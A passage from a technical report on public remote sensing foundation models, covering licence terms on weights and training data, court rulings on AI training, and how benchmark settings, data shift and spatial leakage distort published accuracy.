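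The malicious repositories described here were mostly language models or imitations of them, and none was a remote sensing model. Attackers who want passwords have reason to prefer language models, which have far more users. But an attacker who wants to get into a particular mapping agency might disguise malware as a crop-mapping encoder, and an attack with so few intended victims could have little effect on counts like these.

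Some cases probably go unnoticed. In JFrog's survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals, only 40% had adopted tools for detecting malicious packages. The respondents work in software, where such tools are familiar, so the share may well be lower among small mapping teams.

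## What do the licences allow?

A model that is free of malware and backdoors can still have a licence that forbids the user's intended use. Most of the geospatial models compared here have licences that allow commercial use. The terms that applied to the training data are harder to find, and courts have not decided how far those terms bind someone who downloads only the weights.

### Five layers of rights

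The images, labels, weights, code and outputs of a model can each have their own terms. With a model that finds ships in harbours, for example, a satellite operator might own the training images, and a university might own the labels, which are boxes that its students drew around the ships. A technology company might have published the encoder's weights, and volunteers might have written the code. The outputs are the list of ships and their positions that the user gets by running the model.

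Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change and share a work, even commercially, if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) also require anyone who distributes software containing the work to release that software under the same licence. Creative Commons licences are common for images and labels. CC BY requires credit. Adding SA (share-alike) requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms, and adding NC (non-commercial) rules out commercial use. With CC0, owners give up their rights as far as the law allows.

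When a work has no licence, its owner keeps all rights by default, so others are not free to use it. *Geospatial Machine Learning Libraries* (2025) notes that even downloading data without a licence is technically illegal, though owners rarely enforce this.

Licence terms can differ within one project. *Open High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2022) describes WorldStrat, a dataset that pairs Sentinel-2 images with sharper ones from Airbus so that models can learn to sharpen Sentinel-2 images. Its creators released the labels, the Sentinel-2 images and the trained weights under CC BY 4.0, but Airbus allows only non-commercial use of its images. A company may therefore sell a service that uses the weights, but not one that uses the Airbus images.

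Some publishers also restrict the use of a model's outputs. The free licence from InstaDeep, an AI company, lets users publish and adapt outputs only for non-commercial purposes. This licence does not cover remote sensing models, but a publisher of satellite models could set the same condition, which would then apply to every map made with them.

### Open images and restricted images

Landsat is the simplest case. The US Geological Survey puts the images in the public domain, so anyone can copy, change and sell them. *SSL4EO-L* (2023) released a family of Landsat datasets and model weights under CC0 and the code under MIT, so a company could use all of it without asking permission.

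Sentinel images are also free to use commercially, but sources describe their terms differently. Ai2 lists the Sentinel-2 images in OlmoEarth's pretraining data under the Copernicus programme's own legal notice, which calls for credit. *SustainBench* (2021), a collection of tests for development projects, lists Sentinel-2 under a share-alike licence, CC BY-SA 3.0 IGO. The European Space Agency uses that licence for finished pictures on its website, which may explain the difference. The difference matters to a company that wants to keep its adapted images private or sell them under its own terms. Such a company should read the Copernicus notice rather than rely on another dataset's summary of it.

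Commercial suppliers set narrower terms. The *Alberta Wells Dataset* (2024) uses images from Planet, which runs a large fleet of small satellites, under an education and research licence. Under this licence, researchers may publish products derived from the images but not the raw images. In an attempt to comply, the dataset provides the images as arrays of numbers, for academic use only. An array of pixel values may still count as a raw image, so a cautious user might want to check with Planet.

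*Sky2Ground* (2026) supplies a script that downloads images from Microsoft's Bing Maps, for personal and non-commercial use, instead of redistributing the images itself. Each user then has to follow Microsoft's terms.

According to *To use or not to use proprietary street view images* (2024), the Google Maps terms forbid bulk downloading and creating content from the images. One of Google's examples of forbidden content is an index of a city's trees made from Street View. Google makes no exception for universities, though it can agree to one in a separate contract.

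Some public datasets contain restricted images. *There Are No Data Like More Data* (2023), a review of Earth observation datasets, concludes that this amounts to copyright infringement and predicts that owners will tolerate it less as the images become more valuable. The same copyright question applies to anyone who wants to build a product from AID, the set of Google Earth scenes used in several of the attack experiments.

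### The terms on the main models

Development Seed, a company that worked on Clay and Prithvi, compared the licences of six geospatial models in November 2024. The table adds three other model families to that list.

| Model | Licence on the weights | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SSL4EO-L | CC0 | None |
| Prithvi, Clay | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence text and notices when sharing |
| Presto, DOFA | MIT | Keep the licence text and notices when sharing |
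| SatMAE, ScaleMAE | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No commercial use |
| OlmoEarth | OlmoEarth Artifact License | Limits on military, defence-related and extractive-industry uses |
| DINOv3 | DINOv3 License | Same licence when sharing; limits on military, nuclear and espionage uses |

Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) costs nothing and does not exclude commercial use. Anyone who shares the weights or a derivative work must do so under the same licence, include a copy of it and display the words "Built with DINOv3". Users own the derivative works they make but cannot release them under Apache 2.0.

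The licence does not define "derivative work". A fully fine-tuned encoder presumably counts, since its weights are altered versions of Meta's. It is less clear whether the *betaearth-dinov3-vitl16* model does, because its uploader shares only the added parameters. Its users have to accept Meta's terms either way, since they also need Meta's encoder. The rules on sharing do not mention maps or other outputs, for which the licence uses a separate term elsewhere. A company can therefore probably sell a map made with DINOv3 without attaching Meta's licence to it.

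The licence forbids activities covered by the US rules on arms exports. It also forbids "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls", and lists military, nuclear, espionage and weapons uses as examples. This may rule out every military use or only those that trade law already prohibits, and a defence contractor would be unwise to assume the narrower reading. The phrase "nuclear industries or applications" might also cover a power company that monitors the land around a reactor.

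Meta can change the DINOv3 licence terms with immediate effect, as long as the new ones are "similar in spirit", and anyone who keeps using the model is taken to agree. A flood agency that built its service on DINOv3 might have to accept a new condition or find another encoder during the wet season. If Meta ends a user's licence for a breach, the user must delete the weights.

Apache 2.0 is safer if a publisher later changes its terms, because the permission is irrevocable for anyone who follows the licence's conditions. The publisher can put different terms on the next version but cannot withdraw permission to use the old one. Software companies have needed this kind of protection. When the makers of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, changed its licence, more than 140 companies moved within six weeks to a copy that kept the open terms.

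Meta also does not guarantee that its weights avoid infringing other people's rights, and users agree to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the weights. Users cannot confirm from the licence that Meta had permission to train on the Maxar images, though nothing suggests that it lacked permission.

**OlmoEarth.** Ai2 releases the weights (*OlmoEarth-v1-Nano*) and the code (*A library for developing earth system foundation models*) under its own licence. The licence allows people to use, change and share the model freely but restricts military, defence-related and extractive-industry applications. Some ordinary projects fall close to these limits. For example, many countries send soldiers to rescue people from floods, and they might want a flood map made with OlmoEarth. A regulator might use the model to find abandoned oil wells that leak methane. Both should ask Ai2 before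 they start.

Ai2 also asks users to follow its separate *Responsible use guidelines*, which list uses to avoid, including feeding a model's output into systems that influence decisions or policies without a human in the loop. An insurer that paid flood claims automatically based on an OlmoEarth map could follow the limits on industries and still go against the guidelines.

Ai2 released the pretraining dataset under different terms, CC BY 4.0, which does not exclude any industry, so a mining company could train its own encoder on data that Ai2 used for OlmoEarth. But the dataset includes layers from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map. Its licence, the ODbL, requires people who share an adapted database to keep it under the same terms. Ai2 lists this clearly on the dataset's page, although someone who read only the CC BY tag would miss it.

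### A misleading tag on DOTA

DOTA is a large collection of aerial and satellite images for training models to find objects such as ships, planes and vehicles. The uploader of a Hugging Face copy, *DOTA v2 Dataset with OBB*, tagged it CC BY 4.0 but also included the dataset's own terms. Those terms allow academic, research and other non-commercial uses. They forbid commercial use, modification and redistribution without the copyright holder's permission.

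Suppose that a port-security company searches Hugging Face for datasets with licences that allow commercial use, finds this copy and reads only the tag. It would wrongly conclude that it could do all of the following:

- Train a ship detector on the images and sell it.
- Cut the large images into tiles and correct some of the boxes, which would be a modification.
- Send a copy to a contractor, which would be redistribution.
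- Meet its obligations by crediting DOTA. The images belong to other people, including Google, the owners of two Chinese satellite systems and the mapping company CycloMedia, and the Google Earth images remain subject to Google's terms.

If the company then released its detector under Apache 2.0, it would pass the mistake on to its customers. The upload may also break the ban on redistribution, unless the uploader had permission.

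Another copy, called *dota*, has a more accurate label, CC BY-NC 4.0, but the text below the label is narrower and allows only academic use. If a charity used DOTA to count fishing boats, its use would be non-commercial but might not be academic. CC BY-NC also lets people pass on copies, which the terms pasted into the other upload forbid. Since the two copies give different versions of the terms, a user has to check DOTA's own website.

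Both uploaders included terms that contradict or narrow their labels, so they do not seem to have meant to hide anything. The mistake would mislead people who search by tag and software that reads only the tag.

### How often terms disappear

The most detailed measurement comes from Jewitt, Li and colleagues in *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026). They traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset, through a Hugging Face model trained on it, to an application found on GitHub that loads the model. They sorted the licence labels into seven categories, such as permissive, share-alike and unknown, and checked whether the category changed along each chain.

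In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. When a dataset had no licence, the model trained on it usually had one, so a user who checked only the model would not notice that the dataset's licence was missing.

A few popular datasets caused most of these licence mismatches. ImageNet-1K, for example, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one. A team that fine-tunes an Apache-licensed ImageNet encoder on aerial scenes is relying on permissions that ImageNet's declared terms do not grant.

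Among the 87,639 chains in which all three items had a declared licence, permissive labels lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Labels in every category with stronger obligations lasted less than 7% of the time. Share-alike labels, for example, lasted in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%. Permissive labels replaced most of those that disappeared.

These survival rates are better evidence that users cannot trust the last label in a chain than that 93% of developers broke a licence. Suppose a developer writes a mapping application, puts an MIT licence on the code and has the application download OlmoEarth when it runs. The MIT licence covers the developer's code, and Ai2's terms still apply to the weights. Jewitt and colleagues would record that Ai2's category had disappeared, even if the developer told every user in the application's instructions to read Ai2's licence.

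*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the same group a year earlier, reached a similar conclusion. It found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Only 20.7% of non-commercial labels on datasets carried over to models trained on those datasets. A commercial licence on a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's training data allowed commercial use.

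*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) audited datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause to check whether their files included the full licence text and a copyright notice.

| Labelled as permissive | Number checked | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
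| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Seven of the 462 datasets and models from 15 leading publishers on Hugging Face had both the licence text and the notice. When a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing licence text could leave a user without valid permission. The risk seems modest when the publisher owns the work and chose the label. IBM, for example, would have little reason to sue someone for relying on an Apache tag that IBM had applied. The risk is greater for a re-upload, where the missing copyright notice might have been the only record of who owns the work.

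All three studies track only labels and files, not what owners intended or what courts would decide. The two 2026 studies could follow only models that declare their training data. These make up 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face and are mostly popular ones, so results for the other 93% might be better or worse. None of the studies reports separate figures for remote sensing.

The July study counted the label "other" as unknown. The *dota* copy has "other" as its main tag, with CC BY-NC named beside it. The study's method would probably treat this copy as having no licence, but count the misleading CC BY 4.0 copy as properly labelled. Ai2's *OlmoEarth-v1_1-Base* page had no licence tag, although its description named the licence.

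### Do a dataset's terms bind the weights?

The port-security company has to copy the DOTA images to train on them, which requires permission or a legal exception. Its legal position is weaker than that of a customer who downloads the trained weights, because the customer never copies an image. The customer's position depends mainly on whether the dataset's terms also apply to the weights.

Model weights might inherit the licence terms of the training images, because they are computed from those images and could count as a compressed copy or a derived work. Some models can reproduce parts of their training data, which makes this more plausible. The opposing view is that weights record general patterns, such as what water looks like in infrared, and that nobody owns those patterns.

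The opposing view is more plausible for a typical satellite encoder such as Prithvi. Its 4.2 million training samples each contain four images of 256 by 256 pixels in six bands, or about 6.6 trillion pixel values in all. The smaller Prithvi model has about 300 million weights, or about one for every 22,000 pixel values. It could not store more than a small fraction of its training images in recognisable form, though it might have memorised a few.

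A data owner can also try to extend licence terms to trained models by contract. Ai2's older ImpACT licences count a model trained on the data as a derivative and apply limits on use to derivatives as well. Anyone who accepts such a licence and trains a model has agreed to this. The owner would have more difficulty enforcing the terms against someone who later finds the weights on another website and never accepted the licence.

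Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can own weights. Copyright protects what people create, but an optimisation program calculates the weights. Developers can answer that they chose the data, the design and the training method. If copyright does not cover weights, the limits in the DINOv3 and OlmoEarth licences would depend largely on contract. Those limits would still matter to an agency that clicked "I Accept", but might not bind someone who obtained a copy elsewhere. Jewitt and colleagues cite the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who think many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally weak.

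Court rulings up to late 2026 answer only part of this question. The closest US case to remote sensing is Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross Intelligence for training a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries that editors write for points in court opinions. In February 2025 a federal judge decided that this was not fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the ruling as the first US decision on fair use in AI training.

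Ross appealed, in what Baker Botts calls the first federal appeal on the question. Sterne Kessler's "Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence" reports that at the June 2026 hearing, the judges seemed to doubt that a tool with the same function as the original could qualify as fair use. "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court ruled on 29 September that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. The judges distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether training generative AI is fair use.

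Most satellite models are not generative either. They classify pixels or find objects, so their developers may get less help from rulings that favour chatbot developers. Court opinions, like Landsat images, are in the public domain, and the headnotes, like many labels, are annotations that a company paid people to write. A firm that trained a building-mapping model on a competitor's labelled buildings, then sold maps to the same customers, would be in a position much like Ross's. A university that used the same labels to study urban growth would have a stronger defence because it would not compete with anyone.

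Two California judges found in favour of AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use, but not acquiring and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge accepted fair use on the evidence in that case. *Bartz* suggests that how a developer obtained the data can matter as much as the training, which is a concern for anyone who bulk-downloaded images from a map website against its terms.

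European courts have looked more directly at weights. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs. A Munich court decided the same month that a language model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised. The decisions are compatible if the test is whether the model can reproduce the work. The weights of an encoder used to map floods would probably not count as a copy under that test.

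The law is firmer on code and redistribution. Jewitt and colleagues cite a US case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright, and a 2024 French case in which the telecoms company Orange had to pay substantial damages for breaking the GPL. A company that shares a model without the required notices, or ships GPL code inside a closed-source product, therefore faces a clearer legal risk than one that only uses weights of uncertain origin.

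None of these rulings decides whether a non-commercial licence term on satellite images applies to an encoder trained on them, or to a map made with that encoder.

### How to trace a licence upstream

Software can do only part of this work. LicenseRec, a prototype built by Jewitt's group, compares the declared licences of linked items and could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications. It cannot correct a wrongly declared licence or find a dataset that nobody declared. A person has to check for these problems, and can start from the model and trace back to its datasets.

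1. Write down the planned use: who will use the model, whether anyone will pay, and whether the team will share the weights or only the maps. It is hard to apply a term like "non-commercial" without a particular use in mind.

2. Read the licence for the exact version, not just its tag. Ai2's *OlmoEarth-v1-Nano* repository, for example, has a LICENSE.txt file beside the weights. Follow links to other documents, such as guidelines on use, and save dated copies in case the publisher changes them.

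3. Find the model it was built from. Hugging Face pages can name it in a `base_model` field, though about 70% of models leave that out. Read its licence too, and continue back to a model that somebody trained from nothing. If a page names two different starting models, as *prithvi-sen1floods11* does, ask the owner which is right.

4. List the training datasets, using the model's page first and then the paper. If the publisher does not disclose them, record the terms as unknown.

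5. Look up each dataset at its original source, and check the images and labels separately. This may mean writing to people. The researchers who built *SATIN* (2023), a collection of satellite datasets, learned the terms of several only by contacting their creators. They gave SATIN no overall licence and kept each dataset's own terms, which makes later tracing easier.

6. Check the code. A team that only publishes maps can use GPL software without releasing its own code. A team that distributes a program containing GPL code has to release that program under the GPL.

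7. Check the images that the finished model will process. A permissive encoder gives no right to run it on Google's images and sell the result.

8. Compare every term with the planned use, and note each conflict or gap.

A company might want to fine-tune OlmoEarth and sell crop maps to farmers. Ai2's licence restricts use in some industries, but farming is not one of them, so the weights look suitable. Landsat and two of the map layers in the pretraining data are in the public domain, and most of the other layers require only credit. The main uncertainty is OpenStreetMap's share-alike terms, which matter only if a court decides that they carry over to weights. The company's own labels may be a bigger problem. If it bought them from a survey firm, the contract might allow internal analysis but not use in a product for sale.

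When a licence term conflicts with the company's plan, the company can ask the owner for permission, replace the dataset or choose another encoder. If the owner does not reply, the company still does not have permission. Resolving the conflict before fine-tuning takes the least work, because removing a dataset afterwards means retraining the model.

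## Do published results justify relying on a model?

Published results can help a team decide which models to try, but they are too inconsistent to justify relying on one. Papers report very different scores for the same model on the same dataset, and the test setup often changes a score by more than the gap between the leading models. Some public models clearly beat a small network trained from scratch, especially when labels are scarce. On other tasks the small network does as well or better, so a team has to test on its own region.

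### Conflicting scores for the same model

*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. Two language models extracted each paper's methods and results, and one of the researchers checked the entries on which the two disagreed. The papers tested models on 401 datasets. About a third used none of the ten most popular datasets, so nobody could rank all the models from the published results.

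Corley and colleagues then found 252 cases where at least two papers had used the same model, dataset, type of score and general training method, so their results should have matched. The median difference was 0.1 points, but 47 cases differed by at least 5 points and 18 by at least 10.

One of the largest gaps between published scores is for CROMA, a model that combines radar and optical images, on a dataset of cashew plantations. One paper reports a score of 30.1 and another reports 62.2. Both used mean intersection over union (mIoU), a common score for maps. For each class, the tester counts the pixels that both the map and the labels assign to the class, divides by the number that either assigns to it, and then averages over the classes. If the labels mark 100 pixels as cashew and the model marks 100, with 80 in common, the score for cashew is 80 / 120, or 67%. The two papers leave out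 too much detail to tell whether the gap comes from a mistake or from a difference in method, such as a different decoder.

Corley and colleagues suggest several possible causes for such gaps. Researchers may copy a rival model's score from a paper that split the data differently or used other bands, or they may rerun the rival model with less tuning than its developers gave it. It is also often unclear why a new model does well. Of the 126 papers that name their pretraining data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. Developers who introduce a new design and new data together cannot tell which one helped unless they test each separately.

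The variety of tasks in remote sensing doesn't explain a 32-point disagreement on one dataset, though it is a fair objection to a single league table. Some researchers argue that the field is too varied for common tests, since a flood model and a building detector have little in common. Corley and colleagues recommend that developers release their weights, use a shared core of datasets, mark copied scores, report the variation between runs, and separate the effects of design and data. They also want the field to adopt one testing program.

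### How test choices change the score

In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) released such a program in November 2026. Some of them had worked on the audit. They tested 100 models on 20 datasets with the same code, then changed one setting at a time.

How testers prepare images can greatly affect a model's score. Many encoders are designed for images 224 pixels wide, so testers have to enlarge smaller ones. They also have to normalise the pixel values by rescaling them to the range the encoder requires. Some datasets store Sentinel-2 brightness as a fraction between 0 and 1, while others store the same measurement multiplied by 10,000. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which resizing and normalisation alone raised accuracy by 11 points on EuroSAT and by 32 points on So2Sat, another satellite dataset. In their own tests, changing the normalisation moved scores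 by up to 37.5 points, although the average change was under 2.

Some datasets store the blue band before the red, and others store red first. Mixing them up can go unnoticed, because a model that receives blue in place of red still produces a prediction. Such mistakes are easy to make. When the developers of several models reviewed the new program, they found problems in how it had prepared the inputs.

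The amount of training also changes how models rank. A quick way to test a frozen encoder is to give each test image the most common label among the five training images with the most similar features. Training a final layer instead raised scores by 15.3 points on average, and it moved one model's average rank from 33rd to 16th and another's from 6th to 13th. Full fine-tuning changed the order again, so a team that plans to fine-tune the whole model shouldn't choose an encoder from a table of frozen results.

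Many of the remaining differences are too small to matter. The average scores of the five best models for classifying colour images were within 1.2 points of each other. When Lehmann and colleagues compared pairs of the ten best models on single datasets, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped 73% of the time. A lead of half a point is therefore a poor reason to choose a model, although overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good.

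### Satellite models and general image models

With the settings fixed, which model performs best depends mainly on the images. The table gives the mIoU that Lehmann and colleagues reported for four public models, adapted with the low-rank method described earlier. The two DINOv3 models received only the red, green and blue bands, while OlmoEarth and TerraMind received all the bands they support.

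| Model | Floods (Sentinel-2) | Burn scars | Crop fields | Aerial land cover | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, web version | 76.3 | 89.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 | 88.5 |
| DINOv3, satellite version | 74.8 | 89.3 | 60.4 | 56.3 | 87.9 |
| OlmoEarth v1.2 base | 88.8 | 92.4 | 63.9 | 45.7 | 86.0 |
| TerraMind v1 large | 87.0 | 90.8 | 60.2 | 47.0 | 86.2 |

OlmoEarth scored 12.5 points higher than the web version of DINOv3 on flood mapping and 10.6 points lower on aerial land cover. Across all 14 mapping datasets, DINOv3 had the best average rank and OlmoEarth came tenth, so a flood agency that followed the overall ranking would have picked the weaker of the two models for floods.

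Much of OlmoEarth's lead on floods probably comes from the infrared bands. On radar images of floods, where neither model had infrared, OlmoEarth scored 81.1 and a general model pretrained on everyday photographs scored 81.2.

Small gains can also require much more computing. On the building dataset, the best frozen encoder beat a much smaller one by 0.9 points but needed 5.9 times as much computing. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that mapping a million square kilometres would take about 10.6 days on one graphics processor with the larger encoder and 1.8 days with the smaller one.

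### TerraMind and THOR

A closer comparison of two models suggests that users' settings can matter more than their choice of model. *Now We Know?* (Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues, 2026) compared TerraMind with THOR, another ESA-funded model, on ten tasks. Developers of both models took part, which makes it less likely that the team set up either one badly.

TerraMind always divides images into patches 16 pixels wide, but THOR's users can choose a width between 4 and 32 pixels. Smaller patches preserve more detail, though halving the width roughly quadruples the encoder's computation.

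When both models used 16-pixel patches, TerraMind scored 3.3 points higher than THOR on Sen1Floods11 and 4.5 points higher on burn scars. When THOR used smaller patches, the gap on Sen1Floods11 shrank to 0.3 points, and THOR scored 87.3 on sea ice mapping, against 75.5 for TerraMind. In a closer analysis of four datasets, patch size and decoder together explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. In a side experiment, a small version of TerraMind, partly retrained with 4-pixel patches, scored 91.9 on Sen1Floods11, higher than any official version of either model.

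Most of these results come from a single training run, and the team warns that gaps under about one point might not recur. The sea ice result is also less certain than its size suggests, because the training and test images in that dataset seem to differ in unstable ways.

### When a small network does as well

The usual baseline for mapping is U-Net, a fairly small network that labels every pixel. A team can train it from scratch on its own images. Schindlegger and colleagues compared U-Net with TerraMind and THOR using different numbers of labelled images. The table gives mIoU after full fine-tuning, averaged over at least three runs. The THOR results use 4-pixel patches.

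| Task and labelled images | THOR | TerraMind | U-Net from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, 13 images | 88.8 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Floods, 126 images | 89.9 | 89.0 | 87.1 |
| Burn scars, 25 images | 74.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Burn scars, 262 images | 82.7 | 86.2 | 86.5 |

For floods, THOR did better with 13 labelled images than U-Net did with 126. That would save a lot of work for an agency that has to label a new type of flood quickly. For burn scars, U-Net did better even with 25 images. Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that the burn-scar images, which come from NASA's harmonised archive, differ from the images used to pretrain the two public models.

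Results for ice and snow are similar. *Cryo-Bench* (2026) compared 13 geospatial foundation models on six mapping datasets. When the foundation models' encoders were frozen, a U-Net trained from scratch had the highest average score (69.3), followed by TerraMind (67.9). With a tenth of the labels, five of the foundation models beat the U-Net. With all the labels, four beat it when each encoder was fine-tuned with a carefully chosen learning rate.

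Public models can also help when a team has labels from one region and needs maps of another. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) got weak results from training methods designed to work across regions. Ordinary training on top of OpenAI's CLIP encoder did better than even recent specialised methods.

Pretraining therefore seems most valuable when labels are few, but the burn-scar results are a reason not to assume this. A team with several hundred labelled images has good reason to train a U-Net before committing to a public encoder.

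### Places and sensors missing from pretraining

Choosing an encoder pretrained on images of one's own region seems natural. *Pretrain Where?* (Kaur, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining the same model on seven datasets of about 700,000 images each. Six datasets each covered one continent, and the seventh drew equally from all six continents. The table gives accuracy on a worldwide test of urban scenes.

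| Pretraining images | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Europe only | 33% | 66% |
| All six continents | 23% | 54% |
| Africa only | 15% | 30% |
| None | 12% | 22% |

Pretraining on European images also gave the best results in tests on other continents, so a team working in Africa would have gained nothing by choosing the model pretrained on African images. The spread of images across continents, climates or land cover was only weakly related to performance. The variety of pixel values within each image predicted performance much better, though a correlation across ten datasets does not prove that this variety caused the difference.

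By contrast, an earlier study from the same group, *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues, 2025), found that balanced global sampling usually beat narrower choices. With one model, pretraining only on undisturbed forests gave worse results for North American ecological zones than no pretraining. However, the two studies used different models, and the earlier one did not test a Europe-only dataset. It also found that the differences shrank once users had thousands of labels. For now, where the pretraining images came from is a poor guide to where a model will work.

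Sensors missing from the pretraining data can matter more. TerraMind's pretraining data include radar, but its frozen features were almost useless for mapping sea ice from radar with a simple final layer. They scored 9.2, compared with 62.7 after fine-tuning. For snow, Schindlegger and colleagues used Sentinel-3, a satellite sensor absent from TerraMind's pretraining data, and matched its bands to the nearest Sentinel-2 bands. TerraMind's estimates were usable, with a typical error of 9.0, compared with 5.9 for THOR, which had trained on Sentinel-3.

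Accuracy usually falls in a new region, whatever the model. *EarthScape* (2025), a test of geological mapping, reports that scores fell by about 9% to 23% in a different region, depending mostly on the input data. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026) found that pretraining helped when labels were limited, but models still transferred poorly to new places.

### Blur, haze and other natural changes

Benchmark images are usually cleaner than images taken during a storm. *REOBench* adds 12 kinds of fault to aerial and satellite images, including cloud, haze, blur, missing strips and compression, each at five strengths. On AID scenes, the model SatMAE++ fell from 91% accuracy to an average of 68% across the faults, and to 29% with motion blur. GeoRSCLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs, fell only from 97% to 92%, though its accuracy still dropped to 71% with motion blur.

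The model whose score falls least on damaged images isn't always the best choice. When *REOBench* tested models on labelling every pixel in an image, a small version of GeoRSCLIP lost 5.2 points and Scale-MAE lost 8.9, but Scale-MAE still scored higher on the damaged images, at 60.0 compared with 46.3. All the damage was artificial, and the test used high-resolution colour images, so the results may not apply to Sentinel-2 models in real haze. They also provide little evidence about deliberate perturbations.

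*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested models under real changes, using pairs of datasets that differ in place, date, sensor or source. No model was best overall. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three models ranked first for one or two kinds of change. Schindlegger and colleagues report that, in these results, fine-tuning the encoder did not make models more robust to a new sensor or data source and sometimes made them less robust.

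Confidence scores can become unreliable too. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it gives a probability of 80% are right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested calibration under changes like these and found that the ranking of models shifted substantially under most conditions.

### Rejecting unreliable predictions

One response is to have software withhold doubtful predictions so that a person can check them. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, combined three warning signs:

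- The place differs from the pretraining sites, for example in elevation or land cover.
- The encoder's features for the image are far from its features for pretraining images.
- Several copies of the user's model, trained separately, disagree about the image.

A small decision tree combines these signs to accept or reject each prediction. The researchers counted a map as a failure if its F1 score, which penalises both missed pixels and false alarms, was below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The last column shows the results for disagreement alone.

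| Task | Failures in all images | After rejecting half, all signs | After rejecting half, disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Floods | 21% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Landslides | 53% | 42.5% | 41.2% |

The method worked well for burn scars, but most of the benefit for floods came from disagreement alone, and landslide maps remained unreliable. The landslide test had only 68 images, so small differences mean little. Rejecting half the images leaves many for people to check, which may be impossible in an emergency.

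To measure disagreement, users must train several models, but they need no information from the publisher. Checking for the other two signs requires details of the pretraining data, which users of AlphaEarth and the satellite version of DINOv3 don't have. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that publishers release a compact summary of those data with the weights. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, offer another way to flag unfamiliar images and note that unfamiliar conditions do the most harm in regions with little data.

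### Models that people can run

A good score doesn't help users outside the developer's laboratory if they can't run the model. Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026), in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, looked for the weights, code and documentation of 89 models between October 2025 and January 2026. Two people checked that they gave similar ratings on a shared sample of 20 models, then rated the models.

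| Easiest form of access | Models |
|---|---|
| No public weights | 26 |
| Weights, with little guidance on running them | 19 |
| Weights and a file listing the software required | 18 |
| A working example with sample data | 20 |
| Results from the provider's servers, through code | 1 |
| A graphical interface | 5 |

Of the 63 models that people could use, about 70% had only a basic instruction file, written for readers with the same technical background as the developers. Eight had something better, such as a documentation website or tutorials. Seven came with a public promise of continued service or notice of changes. Only one was fully deposited in a permanent archive, so the rest could disappear if their owners deleted a repository.

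None of the 63 came with documented code for estimating how uncertain each prediction is. Yet when Young and colleagues asked conservation researchers what would most help them trust a model, five of the ten who answered chose a map of how certain its predictions are across an area, while three chose benchmark accuracy. The survey was very small, but it suggests that developers have focused on benchmark accuracy when their users would value uncertainty maps more.

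Young also helped develop Tessera, which did very well in this evaluation, so there is reason for some caution about the broader ratings. The count of missing weights is less of a concern because anyone can check it.

### How neighbouring tiles inflate accuracy

A team's own test can be as misleading as a published one. Suppose the team has labelled 2,000 image tiles, 100 in each of 20 river valleys, and picks 400 at random for testing. A tile in the middle of a valley borders four others. The chance that all four are also in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every test tile borders a training tile. The two tiles may show parts of the same field on the same day, under the same sky conditions.

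Suppose also that the team is choosing between two models. Model A labels 95% of tiles correctly beside its training tiles but only 75% in a new valley. Model B is less accurate than Model A near its training tiles but more accurate elsewhere.

| Test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tiles picked at random | 95% | 90% |
| All 400 tiles from four valleys kept out of training | 75% | 82% |

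Based on the random test, the team chooses model A and expects 50 errors in every 1,000 tiles. In new valleys, model A will make 250 errors per 1,000 tiles, while model B would have made 180. These figures are invented, but Imtiaz and colleagues give the same warning about crop maps tested on randomly chosen pixels.

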